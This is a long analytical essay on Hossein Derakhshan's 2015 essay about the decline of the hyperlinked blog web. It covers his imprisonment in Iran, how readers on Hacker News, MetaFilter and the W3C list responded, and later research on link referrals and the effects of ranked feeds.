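# Hossein Derakhshan's essay "The Web We Have to Save" (2015) and its reception

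## What Derakhshan reported and what he argued

*The Web We Have to Save* is an essay by the Iranian-Canadian blogger Hossein Derakhshan about how the web changed while he was in prison. *Matter*, a magazine on the blogging platform Medium, published it in July 2015, eight months after his release. Derakhshan argues that social media companies have pushed aside an older web of blogs and hyperlinks. He thinks the change has given readers less variety and made citizens less powerful.

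Derakhshan moved from Tehran to Toronto in late 2000 and began blogging in September 2001. That November he published a step-by-step guide to starting a blog in Persian. He also devised the technical solution that made blogging in Persian possible, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Iranian Blogger Hossein Derakhshan Sued for Defamation in Canada*. Iranians had started nearly 100,000 blogs by 2006, when Columbia Journalism Review published *The Man Who Brought Blogging to Iran*. Derakhshan kept a public list of them, new bloggers wrote to him asking to be added, and he became known as the "blogfather". He claims that Iran became one of the top five nations by number of blogs. This roughly fits a February 2004 online census, cited by Human Rights Watch, that ranked Persian third among blog languages, although the census ranked languages rather than countries.

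In 2008 he returned to Tehran, where the authorities arrested him at his family's home on 1 November, according to PEN America's *Iranian-Canadian Journalist Hossein Derakhshan Sentenced*. Derakhshan mistakenly dates his sentence of nearly twenty years to November 2008, the month of his arrest. A court sentenced him on 28 September 2010, after about 19 months of detention without charge, according to Amnesty International's *Iran* (2010). PEN gives the date as 29 September and IranWire as December 2010, but the Committee to Protect Journalists condemned the sentence on 28 September in *‘Blogfather,’ columnist get heavy prison terms in Iran* (2010), and a same-day statement is better evidence. The term was 19½ years, on charges that included cooperation with hostile states, propaganda against the regime and "insulting sanctities", according to the International Campaign for Human Rights in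 Iran's *Iranian Blogger Hossein Derakhshan Sentenced to Over 19 Years in Prison* (2010), which cites an Iranian news site. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, pardoned him in November 2014.

### The argument, from three likes to television

Two weeks after his release, Derakhshan started a new blog, *Ketabkhan* ("book-reader"), on the site of an arts magazine that friends ran. He posted a link to one of his pieces on Facebook. The link appeared with no picture or description, like a classified ad, and got three likes.

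He contrasts this with 2008, when about 20,000 people a day read his blog even though Iran blocked it, and traffic jumped on any site he linked to. In solitary confinement he had thought about a story in the Quran in which persecuted believers fall asleep in a cave and wake 300 years later. One of them goes out to buy food and finds that his coins are obsolete. "The hyperlink was my currency six years ago," Derakhshan writes. He means that bloggers could pass attention to one another without going through a company. A link sent readers to someone else's page, and that person could send them on again. He is describing the open web, where anyone can publish pages at their own address, and anyone can read and link to them without a platform's permission. A platform, such as Facebook or Instagram, is a company's service that hosts what users post and decides how it appears.

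Derakhshan argues that platforms treat a link as just another object, like a photograph or a line of text. Users post one link at a time and wait for likes, whereas a blogger would have put several in a paragraph. A photographer friend told him that pictures uploaded straight to Facebook collected many likes, and Facebook then showed them to more people. When the friend posted links to pictures on his own blog, Facebook displayed the links less prominently, they got few likes, and so fewer people saw them.

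Derakhshan then compares links to gazes. He says theorists of the gaze mostly treat being looked at as a loss of power, but he thinks web pages gain power from it. When a powerful site links to a page, it "brings it into existence". A page that nobody looks at is dead, however many links it contains, because it has no readers to send elsewhere. This is in tension with his praise of the link as a cure for hierarchy. If a page needs a powerful site's attention in order to live, the web of links had a hierarchy too, and he was near the top of it (he writes that he could "empower or embarrass anyone I wanted"). The objection doesn't affect his narrower complaint about Instagram, which is that it gathered an enormous amount of attention and passed almost none of it on. Users could type a web address beside a photo, but it didn't work as a link.

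He sees a philosophy behind all this that he calls the Stream. It makes the feed, the continuous list of posts a platform shows a user, the dominant way of organising information, and it rewards novelty and popularity. A ranking algorithm chooses and orders the posts in a feed, often by predicting what the user will react to. Derakhshan grants that the Stream is convenient and dates its beginnings to before his arrest, but he objects that opinions differ from goods. Nobody minds when a café with bad coffee and rude staff closes, but an unpopular opinion doesn't go away when people stop seeing it, and he thinks the people who hold it grow more radical when they can't get a hearing.

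Derakhshan also discusses control over one's own work. Facebook and Twitter decide what a user's page looks like, and most platforms, he says, no longer let writers move their archives to a server of their own. If American companies closed the accounts of everyone from Iran because of sanctions, he might recover his posts, but he doubts he could get back his profile's address. He considers a domain name safer because its owner pays for it, and paying customers are less exposed to sudden, unexplained decisions.

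Derakhshan's greatest fear about centralisation is that it leaves everyone with much less power against governments and companies, partly through surveillance. He argues that governments that cooperate with Facebook know more about their citizens than Iran's does, because Iran controls the network but has no legal access to the companies. But he finds being controlled more frightening than being watched. He repeats a research finding that Facebook can know people better than their parents do from 150 likes, and concludes that "predictability means control". He states this conclusion in a single sentence and gives no example of a prediction being used to control someone.

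Late in the essay, he wonders whether he has been worrying about the wrong thing and whether text itself is disappearing. He calls the early web, which imitated books, a "books-internet". He describes its successor as a television-internet that is linear, passive and dominated by images, with Facebook as a personal channel that keeps broadcasting while the user scrolls. Television became the main theme of his later writing. He also remarks that Iran doesn't take Instagram seriously enough to block it, which he treats as a sign of how harmless the web has become. But Iranian officials had tried to censor parts of Instagram. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2015* describes a minister announcing a selective filter, which stopped working once the company encrypted its traffic.

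### One article by two routes

Suppose Derakhshan has written a thousand words on a new Persian novel, with links to two other reviews.

When Derakhshan published a piece on his own site, hoder.com, in 2008, he alone decided the headline, layout and links. His hosting company had to be willing to carry it, and readers inside Iran had to get round the state's filter. Regular readers typed in the address. The rest arrived through other bloggers, who either listed his site on a blogroll (a standing list of recommended blogs) or quoted the piece and linked to it. He told Angela Maiello in *Why the Web Is Dying* that comments connected readers with authors, while links connected authors with each other. According to the Encyclopaedia Iranica, many Persian blogs worked as "filters", picking out pages and adding a brief comment. Whether a piece spread therefore depended on people choosing to recommend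 it, and bloggers with large readerships counted for far more than those with small ones.

In 2015 he publishes the same text on the magazine's site and pastes the link into Facebook. Facebook's software fetches the page and builds a preview from tags in its code that give a title, description and picture. The company set out what it wanted in *Sharing Best Practices for Websites & Mobile Apps*, a guide that was online in December 2014. According to its current *A Guide to Sharing for Webmasters*, the software guesses these details when a page lacks the tags.

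Facebook ranked posts by scoring each one on the user's past reactions and relationship to the person posting. According to figures a Facebook engineer gave reporters in 2013, which appear in Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?*, the median user had about 1,500 possible posts each day, and Facebook put about 300 of them into the feed. If 200 of Derakhshan's friends open Facebook that day and his link scores like an average post, 40 of them get it in their feeds and the other 160 don't. A link with no picture probably does worse. Of the 40, some scroll past and some click "like" without reading, and those likes feed back into the score. A few open the article, and only they can reach the two reviews he linked to.

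In the first case, a reader judges a piece before it spreads, though the readers who matter most are a few prominent bloggers. In the second, Facebook decides whether to spread a piece by predicting how people will react to it on Facebook, which can be quite different from predicting whether anyone would be glad to have read a thousand words about a novel.

### His own sites, and who could shut them

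Derakhshan's own history most directly tests the part of his argument about the safety of owned sites. In 2005 he wrote posts attacking Mehdi Khalaji, a fellow at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, a think tank. On 27 July 2007 Khalaji's lawyers wrote to Derakhshan, to his web host Hosting Matters and to his domain registrar GoDaddy. They alleged defamation and demanded removal of the posts, an apology and $10,000, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Khalaji v. Derakhshan (Letter)* (2007).

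Hosting Matters asked Derakhshan to take down a post, although no court had ruled on the matter. In messages that appear in Global Voices' *Hossein Derakhshan’s blog is suspended* (2007), the company said this was the prudent course "whether the allegations of defamation are valid or not". After he complied, it asked him to remove everything he had written that mentioned Khalaji, in any language. By Derakhshan's account, the company also deleted posts itself from his blogging software's database. In August it closed his accounts.

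He left the episode out of the essay, and it weakens two of his points there. Paying for a service didn't protect him from a sudden decision. He also describes the database on his web server as his backup, but in 2007 he said the host had deleted his posts from that database.

Sanctions were also a danger to blogs outside the platforms. Welch (2005) reported in *The Enemy of My Enemy Can't Be Hosted* that the hosting firms The Planet and GoDaddy were already refusing some Iranian bloggers in 2005, and that GoDaddy cited US government policies. Derakhshan was following that story himself. Four years later the American host Bluehost began suspending Iranian blogs, according to a blogger whom Zuckerman (2009) quotes in *Iranian blogs also at threat at Bluehost*.

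What happened next in 2007 supports his argument, though. Within days his blogs were back online with another company, 1&1, apparently with the disputed posts still in place. He held the domain name separately from the hosting, so he could point hoder.com at a new server and old links could keep working. I wouldn't quite call that independence, but it is a real difference from Facebook, where an expelled user can't take their address to another company.

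Derakhshan nearly lost his domain name while he was in prison. It was due to expire in November 2009, and GoDaddy would not let friends or strangers pay for it. After readers of the community site MetaFilter campaigned, the company renewed it for a year as a courtesy. Its general counsel called this an exception in an interview for Farivar's *GoDaddy renewed Hoder.com for one year as a courtesy*. One participant in the MetaFilter thread *Update on hoder* (2009) noted that squatters had already taken the address of his photo site. Another pointed out that the Internet Archive still held nearly all his old posts, and Derakhshan mentions the Archive in the essay as a last resort.

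### What one returning blogger can show

Many of his worries were familiar by 2015. According to Global Voices' *After 6 Years in Jail, the Iranian ‘Blogfather’ Says Today's Internet Has Changed* (2015), the essay stood out because he tied them to his own experience. His argument therefore depends a good deal on how much that experience can support.

A long absence does help a witness notice change. Derakhshan writes that people notice gradual changes, such as Tehran's new condos and highways, only when normal life has been taken away from them. Someone who used Facebook every day from 2008 to 2014 adjusted to it one feature at a time, but Derakhshan came back expecting a link to bring readers, and the first one he tried did not. His absence was less complete than the image of the cave suggests, however. *Hossein Derakhshan Returns To Evin Prison*, from the International Campaign for Human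 Rights in Iran, reports that the authorities let him out for two days on bail of $1.5 million. According to RFE/RL's *Iran 'Blogfather' Thanks 'His Holiness Ayatollah Khamenei' Following Prison Release*, he had just come back from a two-week leave when he learned of his pardon.

He also compared only two points in time, and much besides Facebook had changed between them. In 2008 he had a political blog that had been gathering readers for seven years, whereas his 2014 blog was new, about books, and on somebody else's site. Iran blocked Facebook, so friends there needed a workaround to see his post. The link may have looked bare because the magazine's page lacked Facebook's tags, though a web where pages need those tags to look presentable is part of what he is complaining about. His standing had changed too. Once a reformist, he had come to support President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad before being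 arrested, and many Iranian journalists regarded him as controversial. Any of these differences could help explain the post's three likes without any bias against links. The photographer's story is better evidence because it compares two ways of posting pictures, but it is second-hand and has no numbers.

Derakhshan may not speak for most Iranian bloggers. *Mapping Iran's Online Public*, a study by John Kelly and Bruce Etling, found about 60,000 routinely updated Persian blogs in 2008, on subjects from politics to poetry and religion. Very few of those bloggers can have had 20,000 readers a day to lose. A blogger with fifty readers might have found more on Facebook, but we can't tell from Derakhshan's testimony. In DW's interview *Iran's 'blogfather'* (2016), he said the web had become a graveyard of abandoned blogs and expired domains. That is a useful observation, but it doesn't explain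 why the blogs died. In Iran, state repression is an obvious possible cause. Freedom House reports that filtering grew more severe after the disputed election of June 2009, and DW's editors added a note to the interview that many Iranian bloggers had gone to prison.

His larger conclusions go well beyond what he saw. He writes that there is "no question" to him that themes and opinions online are less diverse than they were, but he only explains how this could happen and does not measure it. He also infers, from what companies could do with their data, that citizens have become weaker against governments and companies.

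Derakhshan is more hesitant about some of this than the essay's title suggests. He wonders whether he is becoming too strict as he ages, and whether he is watching the natural evolution of a technology. He also says he doesn't know whether people's habits or the platforms' rules are driving the move from reading to watching, and leaves that question to researchers. In Nieman Storyboard's *5(ish) Questions* (2017), he said that he found social networks fun and liked finding out who his readers were, which he had never known as a blogger.

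## How the essay spread and how readers answered it in 2015 and early 2016

The essay appeared on 14 July 2015 and spread first among people who already wrote about technology. The next day Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who studies social media and protest, recommended it on Twitter as an account of how the internet went "from links to likes". Global Voices reproduced her tweet in an article on 17 July. The newsletter NextDraft quoted the passage describing hyperlinks as the eyes of the web in a 15 July item titled *Web or Alive*. Libération ran a French version on 20 July, and Die Zeit's website ran a German one the same month. By September there were translations or write-ups in Italian, Spanish, Norwegian, Turkish and Portuguese. Persian and Arabic translations also appeared.

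The largest measurable response came on Hacker News, a site where programmers and other technology workers post links and vote on them. The user e12e (2015) posted *The Web We Have to Save* there on 3 August, and it received 760 points and 238 comments.

Derakhshan then wrote a sequel, *Death of Hyperlink*, which seems to have been meant for Canadians. In it, he says the death of the web as he knew it shocked him more than the death of the politician Jack Layton or the disappearance of Canada's embassy in Tehran. OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, used the piece in its Save the Link campaign. The piece fit the campaign only loosely, because the campaign mainly opposed copyright rules that would make linking costly or legally risky, whereas Derakhshan was complaining about companies that made links useless. On 29 December the Guardian published an adapted version of the original essay,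 which started a second round of debate.

### What 760 points are worth

Hacker News has no downvote for articles, so 760 points means that roughly 760 people upvoted the post, though they may not have agreed with the essay or finished it. Luck probably affected the score too. An earlier submission of the essay under the same title got little notice, and one commenter wondered whether the second did better because it was posted as the American east coast was waking. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) found a correlation of 0.8 between an article's score on Hacker News and its estimated quality, but also found that articles of similar quality can differ greatly in popularity.

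The number of comments is a poor guide to how many people engaged with the argument, because long stretches of the thread are about replacements for Google Reader (Google's discontinued tool for following blogs), spam on the old discussion network Usenet, and whether taxation is extortion.

One Hacker News commenter thought the essay's success partly refuted it, since a long text had risen quickly to the top of the site. Its success does show that a link could still bring many readers to an argument in 2015. But few writers have six years in prison to write about and a magazine to publish them, and Hacker News is a site for sharing links. An ordinary blog post might have fared very differently.

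There are a few signs that the essay prompted people to act. In the MetaFilter thread *(It used to be) a game of links* (2015), one member wrote that Derakhshan's point had helped push them from reading the site to joining it. In January 2016, engineers discussed the Guardian version on a mailing list of the W3C, the body that sets web standards. Later that year, Derakhshan spoke at the re:publica conference, according to re:publica's *Death of the Hyperlink*, and published *Killing the Hyperlink, Killing the Web* (2016) at an academic conference on hypertext.

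Derakhshan is harder to credit with the wider argument. Global Voices thought the essay stood out because of his personal history, and listed Tufekci, Rebecca MacKinnon and Jillian York among the activists who had been criticising the power of internet companies for years. Similar ideas also appeared afterwards without mention of him. In October, Ingram (2015) wrote in *Facebook, Twitter and the death of the link* that the stream was gaining on the web address and that the web was becoming more like television. He may have taken these ideas from Derakhshan or reached them independently.

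Ingram had new evidence in Facebook's Instant Articles feature, which put publishers' stories entirely inside its app. The Washington Post published everything that way, and Facebook converted links to the Post's own site into links to the Instant Article. But Ingram was less inclined than Derakhshan to blame the platforms for everything. He wrote that many people had never clicked on links, and that blogs began burying links at the bottom of stories as they grew into media companies.

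### Relationships or blogs

Tufekci, who had recommended the essay, soon wrote a reply to it. The economist Brad DeLong quoted her reply at length on 4 August in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. She begins with an advantage of Facebook and Twitter, which are much harder to isolate and ban than a single blogger.

Iran is an awkward case for this claim. Wass (2015) reported in *Iran's Internet Censorship* that the state blocked both sites even though President Hassan Rouhani's administration used social media in its own media strategy. Still, a state that can't filter single pages on an encrypted platform has to block the whole service to silence one person, which has drawbacks for the state. Derakhshan's blog was an easier target, since a lawyer's letter was enough to make his American host close his account in 2007.

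Even when a platform survives, its users can be punished for what they post. Iranian authorities arrested the cartoonist Atena Farghadani in August 2014 for posting an image of a parliamentary vote on reproductive rights. A court later sentenced her to more than 12 years in prison, according to Freedom House.

Tufekci's first complaint about platforms is that they have their own censorship mechanisms. She asks what happens when users attack a product, such as Dove, on a platform where it is a key advertiser, and compares this with television that can't cover climate change because it needs car advertisements. Her worry about incentives is plausible, but in the passage DeLong quotes she gives no example of a platform giving in to an advertiser.

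Tufekci's complaint about the Like button is more precise. She wants to tell friends that she likes their babies or their charity work, but Facebook also treats the click as a request for more posts of that kind, which is the opposite of what she wants. One friend's husband is in an Egyptian jail. People click "like" on this friend's happy posts, so Facebook shows Tufekci those and doesn't prioritise the dark ones. Derakhshan's photographer friend had noticed the ranking algorithm favouring pictures over links. Tufekci's example is worse in a way, because the algorithm filters what passes between two friends, neither of whom is trying to reach an audience.

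She wants to save relationships, and she values links because each one is "a connection between people". She doesn't want to restore the old web of political blogs, which she says mostly political people read and governments could easily target. She doesn't oppose commercial platforms as such, and she favours algorithms that enrich what people see. Relationships are a better thing to save than the blog. They also include much of what Derakhshan valued, since his blogroll and his quotations of other bloggers were ways of recommending people.

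Derakhshan later moved closer to Nachawati Rego's view. When she interviewed him for the Association for Progressive Communications a few months after the essay, he told her that the web was dying and "we can't save it". He now wanted existing networks to show a wider range of voices, and programmers to invent new networks in which links would matter again. He also proposed a universal standard that would give every piece of information inside an app its own web address.

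### Whether growth explains the change

DeLong thought that much of what Tufekci missed was bound to disappear. A decade earlier, he wrote, bloggers were like pioneers in thinly settled country, and their "Little-Weblog-on-the-Prairie culture" could not survive the arrival of everyone else. He wondered how much bigger the audience was for the three pieces the journalist Ezra Klein had written in the past week than for the six Klein wrote on a single day in August 2005. In his view, connection weakens regardless of what Facebook does, because writers know fewer members of a bigger audience and readers who follow more writers read each one less deeply. He left open whether something more important was also happening.

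Growth explains Tufekci's loss better than Derakhshan's. Derakhshan already had a mass audience of strangers in 2008, and he missed being able to send those readers to other sites. Growth doesn't explain why a web address typed under an Instagram photo didn't work as a link, which was a choice by Instagram's owners. A MetaFilter commenter cited Wikipedia as a triumph of hypertext that was still growing in 2015, and it is a good counterexample to any claim that a site can't have both a large audience and dense linking.

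Commenters in e12e's thread made a more technical version of the argument from growth. One said the web was decentralised when most of its users understood technology and became centralised as others joined. Another replied that drivers don't need to be mechanics for transport to be decentralised. The first commenter then changed the argument and said the real issue was incentives, because a company has less to gain by centralising a service for skilled users, who can manage alone and will work around attempts to control them.

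That second version is more convincing, but the history is more complicated than either version. Another commenter pointed out that being online began with large central services such as AOL and CompuServe, so it did not start out open and steadily become centralised. Another wrote that Skype was originally very decentralised, which saved the company from building expensive infrastructure. People with no technical knowledge still used it. So ordinary users don't make centralisation inevitable, although they may do little to resist it.

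Other readers thought spam had done more harm to blogging than Facebook had. Anyone who allowed comments on a blog had to delete a lot of advertising, even with filtering software, and Facebook took that chore away. Derakhshan doesn't discuss this, but it helps explain why people would willingly give up their own sites.

One commenter in the thread quoted the musician Amanda Palmer, who wrote that she and the novelist Neil Gaiman had far larger fanbases than ten years earlier but that their blog readerships had "been halved, quartered, more". Derakhshan's three likes could reflect his lost standing or his change of subject. Palmer's account largely avoids that problem because her following grew while her blog's readership fell, though it is still one person's report, without figures. Another commenter replied to Derakhshan that the number of blogs had risen from about 78 million to about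 250 million since his arrest, but such a count can include abandoned blogs and doesn't measure how many people read them.

### The case for the timeline

Manton Reece, an independent software developer, agreed with Derakhshan about links and shared his irritation with Instagram, but thought he was wrong about the Stream. Reece used the word to mean a timeline of short posts or links, with the newest first. He considered the timeline a valuable invention that independent sites should take back from Twitter and other social networks.

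The two men were partly talking about different things. With a ranking algorithm, a company can favour pictures over links without telling anyone. A plain timeline doesn't allow this, and most blogs had always put their newest posts first. Reece's defence therefore doesn't address the complaint about popularity. It also doesn't answer the complaint about novelty, because a purely chronological list pushes every post down as soon as a new one appears.

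Reece put his view into practice with Micro.blog, which he opened in 2017. It gathers short posts from people's own sites into a chronological timeline and doesn't display counts of likes or followers. The essay didn't prompt the project, since Reece was already working on it when he responded, but Micro.blog shows that a feed can be built from sites its users own.

Derakhshan's later remarks are closer to Reece's view. In 2017 he told Nieman Storyboard that what worried him about social networks was their current algorithms and their growing monopoly over how news and opinion reach people. He called Twitter the most text-based and link-friendly platform apart from Medium, although the web address of his Guardian article lists Twitter as one of three services "killing the web".

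The W3C engineers asked whether the web's design was to blame. Carvalho (2016) thought the foundations were sound but didn't know how much of the centralisation came from the web's architecture and how much from behaviour. Mark Nottingham answered that the web as designed and implemented "heavily encourages centralisation", and that starting something new would probably be easier than changing it.

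Story (2016) replied by distinguishing three layers. Any machine on the internet can exchange data with any other, and any web document can link to any other, but most web applications don't share their data. As an example, he listed collaboration tools in 13 categories and noted that hardly any of the tools worked together. He proposed linked data as a remedy, which applications on different sites can point to and use much as web pages link to one another.

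If Story is right, saving the hyperlink would not be enough. Derakhshan's link worked in 2014, and anyone who clicked it reached his article. But he couldn't take his list of friends out of Facebook, and he had no say in which of them saw the post. Facebook also holds the data on the relationships Tufekci describes, so her aim probably requires something like Story's remedy, or at least a legal right to move that data elsewhere.

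### Readers who had gained something

Many ordinary readers objected that the shift to social media had been good for them. Some Guardian readers said that Facebook showed them more varied views than blogs had, and that it gave a voice to people who hadn't had one. A MetaFilter member felt "way more connected" than before Twitter and Facebook, and found it easier to engage with writers. Like Derakhshan, each of these readers was comparing life before and after social media from one position, though his had been unusually influential. A Hacker News critic cited his boast that he could empower or embarrass anyone he wanted, and argued that social media had given that power to the masses.

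Social media made it easier to publish, but the companies running it kept control of distribution. Derakhshan told Nachawati Rego that a large following no longer guaranteed visibility, because more and more networks charged people, especially new users and organisations, to reach a bigger audience.

Another MetaFilter member replied that Western users may feel comfortable on these networks because they don't really oppose anyone powerful. The records that connect people with their friends also let intelligence agencies map those friendships. The same service can therefore be much more dangerous for a dissident than for someone organising a party, even if the first member was right to feel more connected.

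A third member of the site thought that if Derakhshan had been arrested a year later, he would have been "at ground zero" for Twitter's emergence as a hub for activism, and might be less nostalgic. The dates support the first part, since he was arrested in November 2008, seven months before Iran's disputed election and the protests that made Twitter famous as a political tool. It is much less certain what he would have concluded, because some Iranian scholars argue that people in Iran hardly used Twitter during those protests, and Derakhshan had supported Ahmadinejad, whose re-election the protesters disputed.

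Derakhshan had posted his first tweet in October 2008, to announce that he was moving back to Tehran. He later acknowledged to Nieman Storyboard that Twitter's political impact had surprised him. He said that so many journalists and politicians were using it to bypass intermediaries, which he had once expected of blogs.

The most popular jibe on Hacker News was that Derakhshan had published the essay on Medium, itself a platform, under a medium.com address. Readers had to sign in through Facebook, Twitter or Google to comment. Others defended him, saying he needed an audience, and one suggested that Medium might be less exposed to Iranian restrictions on content. The inconsistency is real, but it also illustrates what he was describing, since a writer who had once drawn readers to his own domain now went to a platform to be heard. He was critical of Medium too, and started a petition asking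 it and similar services to support right-to-left languages, including Persian.

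## What studies show about links, feeds and prediction

Derakhshan and most of his early readers argued from their own experience. Researchers and traffic analysts have since gathered evidence on four of his claims: that links have lost influence, that ranked feeds narrow what people see, that likes make people predictable, and that video is replacing text.

### How much traffic links still carry

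When the essay appeared, a link on Facebook could bring a site a lot of traffic. A month later, Fortune (2015) reported that Facebook supplied 43% of the traffic whose source the analytics firm Parse.ly could track. Among the largest fifth of sites tracked by Chartbeat, another analytics firm, about half got more visitors from Facebook than from Google. However, these figures are for news and media sites, and Derakhshan was promoting a new blog.

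The boom didn't last. Ingram (2016) reports in *Facebook Traffic to U.S. News Sites Has Fallen by Double Digits* that visits from Facebook to some media companies fell by as much as 50% between the first and second quarters of 2016. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) has newer figures from Chartbeat on referrals, or visits through links on other sites, to more than 2,500 news sites. Between May 2023 and November 2025, referrals from Facebook fell by 43% and those from X, formerly Twitter, by 46%. Tobitt (2026) points out in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* that both recovered a little in the last year of that period, Facebook's by 9% and X's by 15%, and that Facebook had started showing more news in January 2025 after favouring video.

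Posts with links accounted for just under 13% of views in Americans' Facebook feeds in 2021, according to *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021) from Meta, Facebook's owner. By the second quarter of 2026 the share was 1.1%, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026). That is a very large drop, though Meta has changed its methods, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable. Recommended posts from strangers now fill over a third of the feed and rarely contain links, but they can't be the main reason for the drop, because even among posts from friends only about 1.5% of views involved a link. The most widely seen outside sites were YouTube, the fundraising site GoFundMe and TikTok, followed by a service for animated pictures.

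None of this proves that a platform demotes links. The visits a site gets from Facebook depend on how many links people post, how many views each link gets and how many viewers click. If people post 1,000 links to a site in a month, each link gets 500 views and 2% of viewers click, the site gets 10,000 visits. It would get 5,000 if people posted half as many links because they had taken up video, if half as many viewers clicked, or if Facebook halved the views. A count of visits can't show which of these happened. Axios (2025) reports that social media referrals to the 100 biggest news sites fell by about 30% over three years, and attributes this partly to the rise of short video.

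Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) reports that traffic with no recorded source, which often comes through apps, email or private messages, grew from about 7% of the total in 2024 to 10% in January 2026.

X's managers have given conflicting accounts of how X treats links. Elon Musk, the owner, had said that X gave posts with links lower priority and that it was better to put the link in a reply. But in October 2025 the head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that "Links are not deboosted", according to Roboin's *Is “posts with links are penalized” on X a myth?* (2025). Roboin also found no penalty for links in the code X published. Bier repeated the denial in April 2026 and said that people were clicking on links more than ever, according to Roboin's *X says link deboosting is a myth* (2026).

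Bier does accept that posts with links tend to spread less. He says readers who open a link often forget to go back and like the post, so X gets no sign that it was any good. X began testing a design that keeps the like button on screen while people read, according to Engadget's *X is testing a new way of opening links in posts*. If Bier is right, a ranking algorithm that counts likes will disadvantage posts whose links people open, even if nobody at X decided to penalize links. This is close to what Derakhshan's photographer friend described on Facebook, and I find it more convincing than a secret penalty.

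X has also deliberately interfered with links. The Markup (2023) found that it was slowing links to Bluesky, Facebook, Instagram, Substack and the membership site Patreon by an average of 2.5 seconds. Because The Markup timed the links directly, this is better evidence of interference than a fall in traffic, but it doesn't show that X ranked those links lower in the feed.

Facebook went further in December 2025 with a test that limited some accounts to two links a month unless they paid. Tobitt (2025), in *Facebook tests charging creators and businesses to post more than two links*, says the test covered some pages and professional profiles but reportedly left out news publishers. Subscriptions cost between $14.99 and $499 a month, according to MediaPost's *Paid Vs. Organic Link-Shares*, and Meta said it wanted to learn whether being able to post more links made subscriptions more attractive.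 The test was small, but it could have limited independent writers with professional profiles, the kind of writers Derakhshan was worried about, while exempting newspapers.

Search engines are the other big source of referrals, and AI systems have begun to compete with them. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes a study by Padilla, Lam, Hollenbeck and Lambrecht, who used desktop browsing records from more than a million Americans in 2022 and 2023. They found 2,041 people who had started using a chatbot at least weekly for three weeks in a row, and compared them with people who hadn't started yet. The new users searched as much as before for about five months. Their searches in traditional engines then began to fall, ending up 21.7% below their earlier average.

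Searches containing words such as "how" and "why" fell sharply, while searches for a named website held steady. Total browsing barely changed. Visits to the 500 biggest sites did not fall significantly, but page requests to the 4.5 million or so sites that make up the bottom quarter of traffic, which presumably include most blogs, fell by 41.8%.

The comparison with later adopters controls for lasting differences between people, such as enthusiasm for technology. It can't rule out that something else changed when a person took up a chatbot, such as starting a new job or switching to searching by phone. The people in the study were also very early users of tools much weaker than today's.

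Google now puts AI answers above its links. A Pew Research Center study of almost 70,000 searches by 900 American adults in March 2025 found that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. Some of that gap may come from differences in the questions, since a summary is more likely to appear when a short answer is enough. Another analysis found that click-through also fell by 41% in a year for searches without a summary, so AI answers can't be the only cause. Google disputes the reports of decline and says total clicks are relatively stable. Chatbots send few readers to news sites, and ChatGPT supplied only 0.02% of referrals to those that Chartbeat follows.

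Readers still visit websites. Weekly page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), partly because bigger publishers found other ways to reach people. The evidence supports Derakhshan's claim that links have become less effective on Facebook and X, though for large news sites most of the decline came after he wrote the essay. His explanation is incomplete, because the platforms' choices are only one cause, and traffic figures can't show how much they contributed.

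### What ranked feeds do to their readers

The largest experiments on ranking took place during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to study about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first while the rest kept the usual ranked feed.

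The results for Facebook only partly fit Derakhshan's claim that ranking reduces diversity. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what people saw in the ranked feed and 48.1% in the chronological one. But the ranked feed also had slightly more from the other political side, 20.7% against 18.7%, which gives a little support to the Guardian readers who said Facebook had shown them more varied views. Ranking mostly displaced content from friends with moderate politics and sources with mixed audiences.

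Chronological order cut uncivil content on Facebook by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election, some to hold back unreliable news. They estimate from other Facebook data that the share of news views that went to unreliable sources fell by about 24% during that period. So Guess and colleagues compared chronological order with a version of Facebook's algorithm that showed less unreliable news than usual, and the normal version might have done worse.

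The experiment found no significant effect on political polarization, knowledge of the election or turnout. A companion experiment cut about 23,000 Facebook users' exposure to like-minded sources by roughly a third, but this didn't measurably change their attitudes either. So a ranked feed can change what people read without changing their opinions, at least over three months late in a campaign, when most people had already made up their minds.

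Experiments on X, however, have found effects on attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered the feeds of 1,256 consenting users for ten days before the 2024 election, using a browser extension so that they didn't need X's permission. Their study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, appeared in *Science* in 2025. Participants who saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The change was small, though the experiment was also short. The researchers didn't establish how long the effect lasted, and *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) describes the accompanying drop in anger and sadness as temporary.

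Piccardi and colleagues altered one kind of post, whereas Guess and colleagues replaced the whole ranking method, which changed many things at once, and some of those changes may have cancelled each other out. For example, removing uncivil posts could make people less hostile, while adding unreliable political posts could make them more hostile.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason for the difference. In 2023, the researchers assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several current issues, including the war in Ukraine. People who moved the other way didn't shift back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking stopped.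 If this also happens on Facebook, switching off the algorithm for three months can't show the effects of having used it for years. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party. The ranked feed on X also showed fewer posts from traditional news organisations, which is closer to Derakhshan's complaint than anything about polarization.

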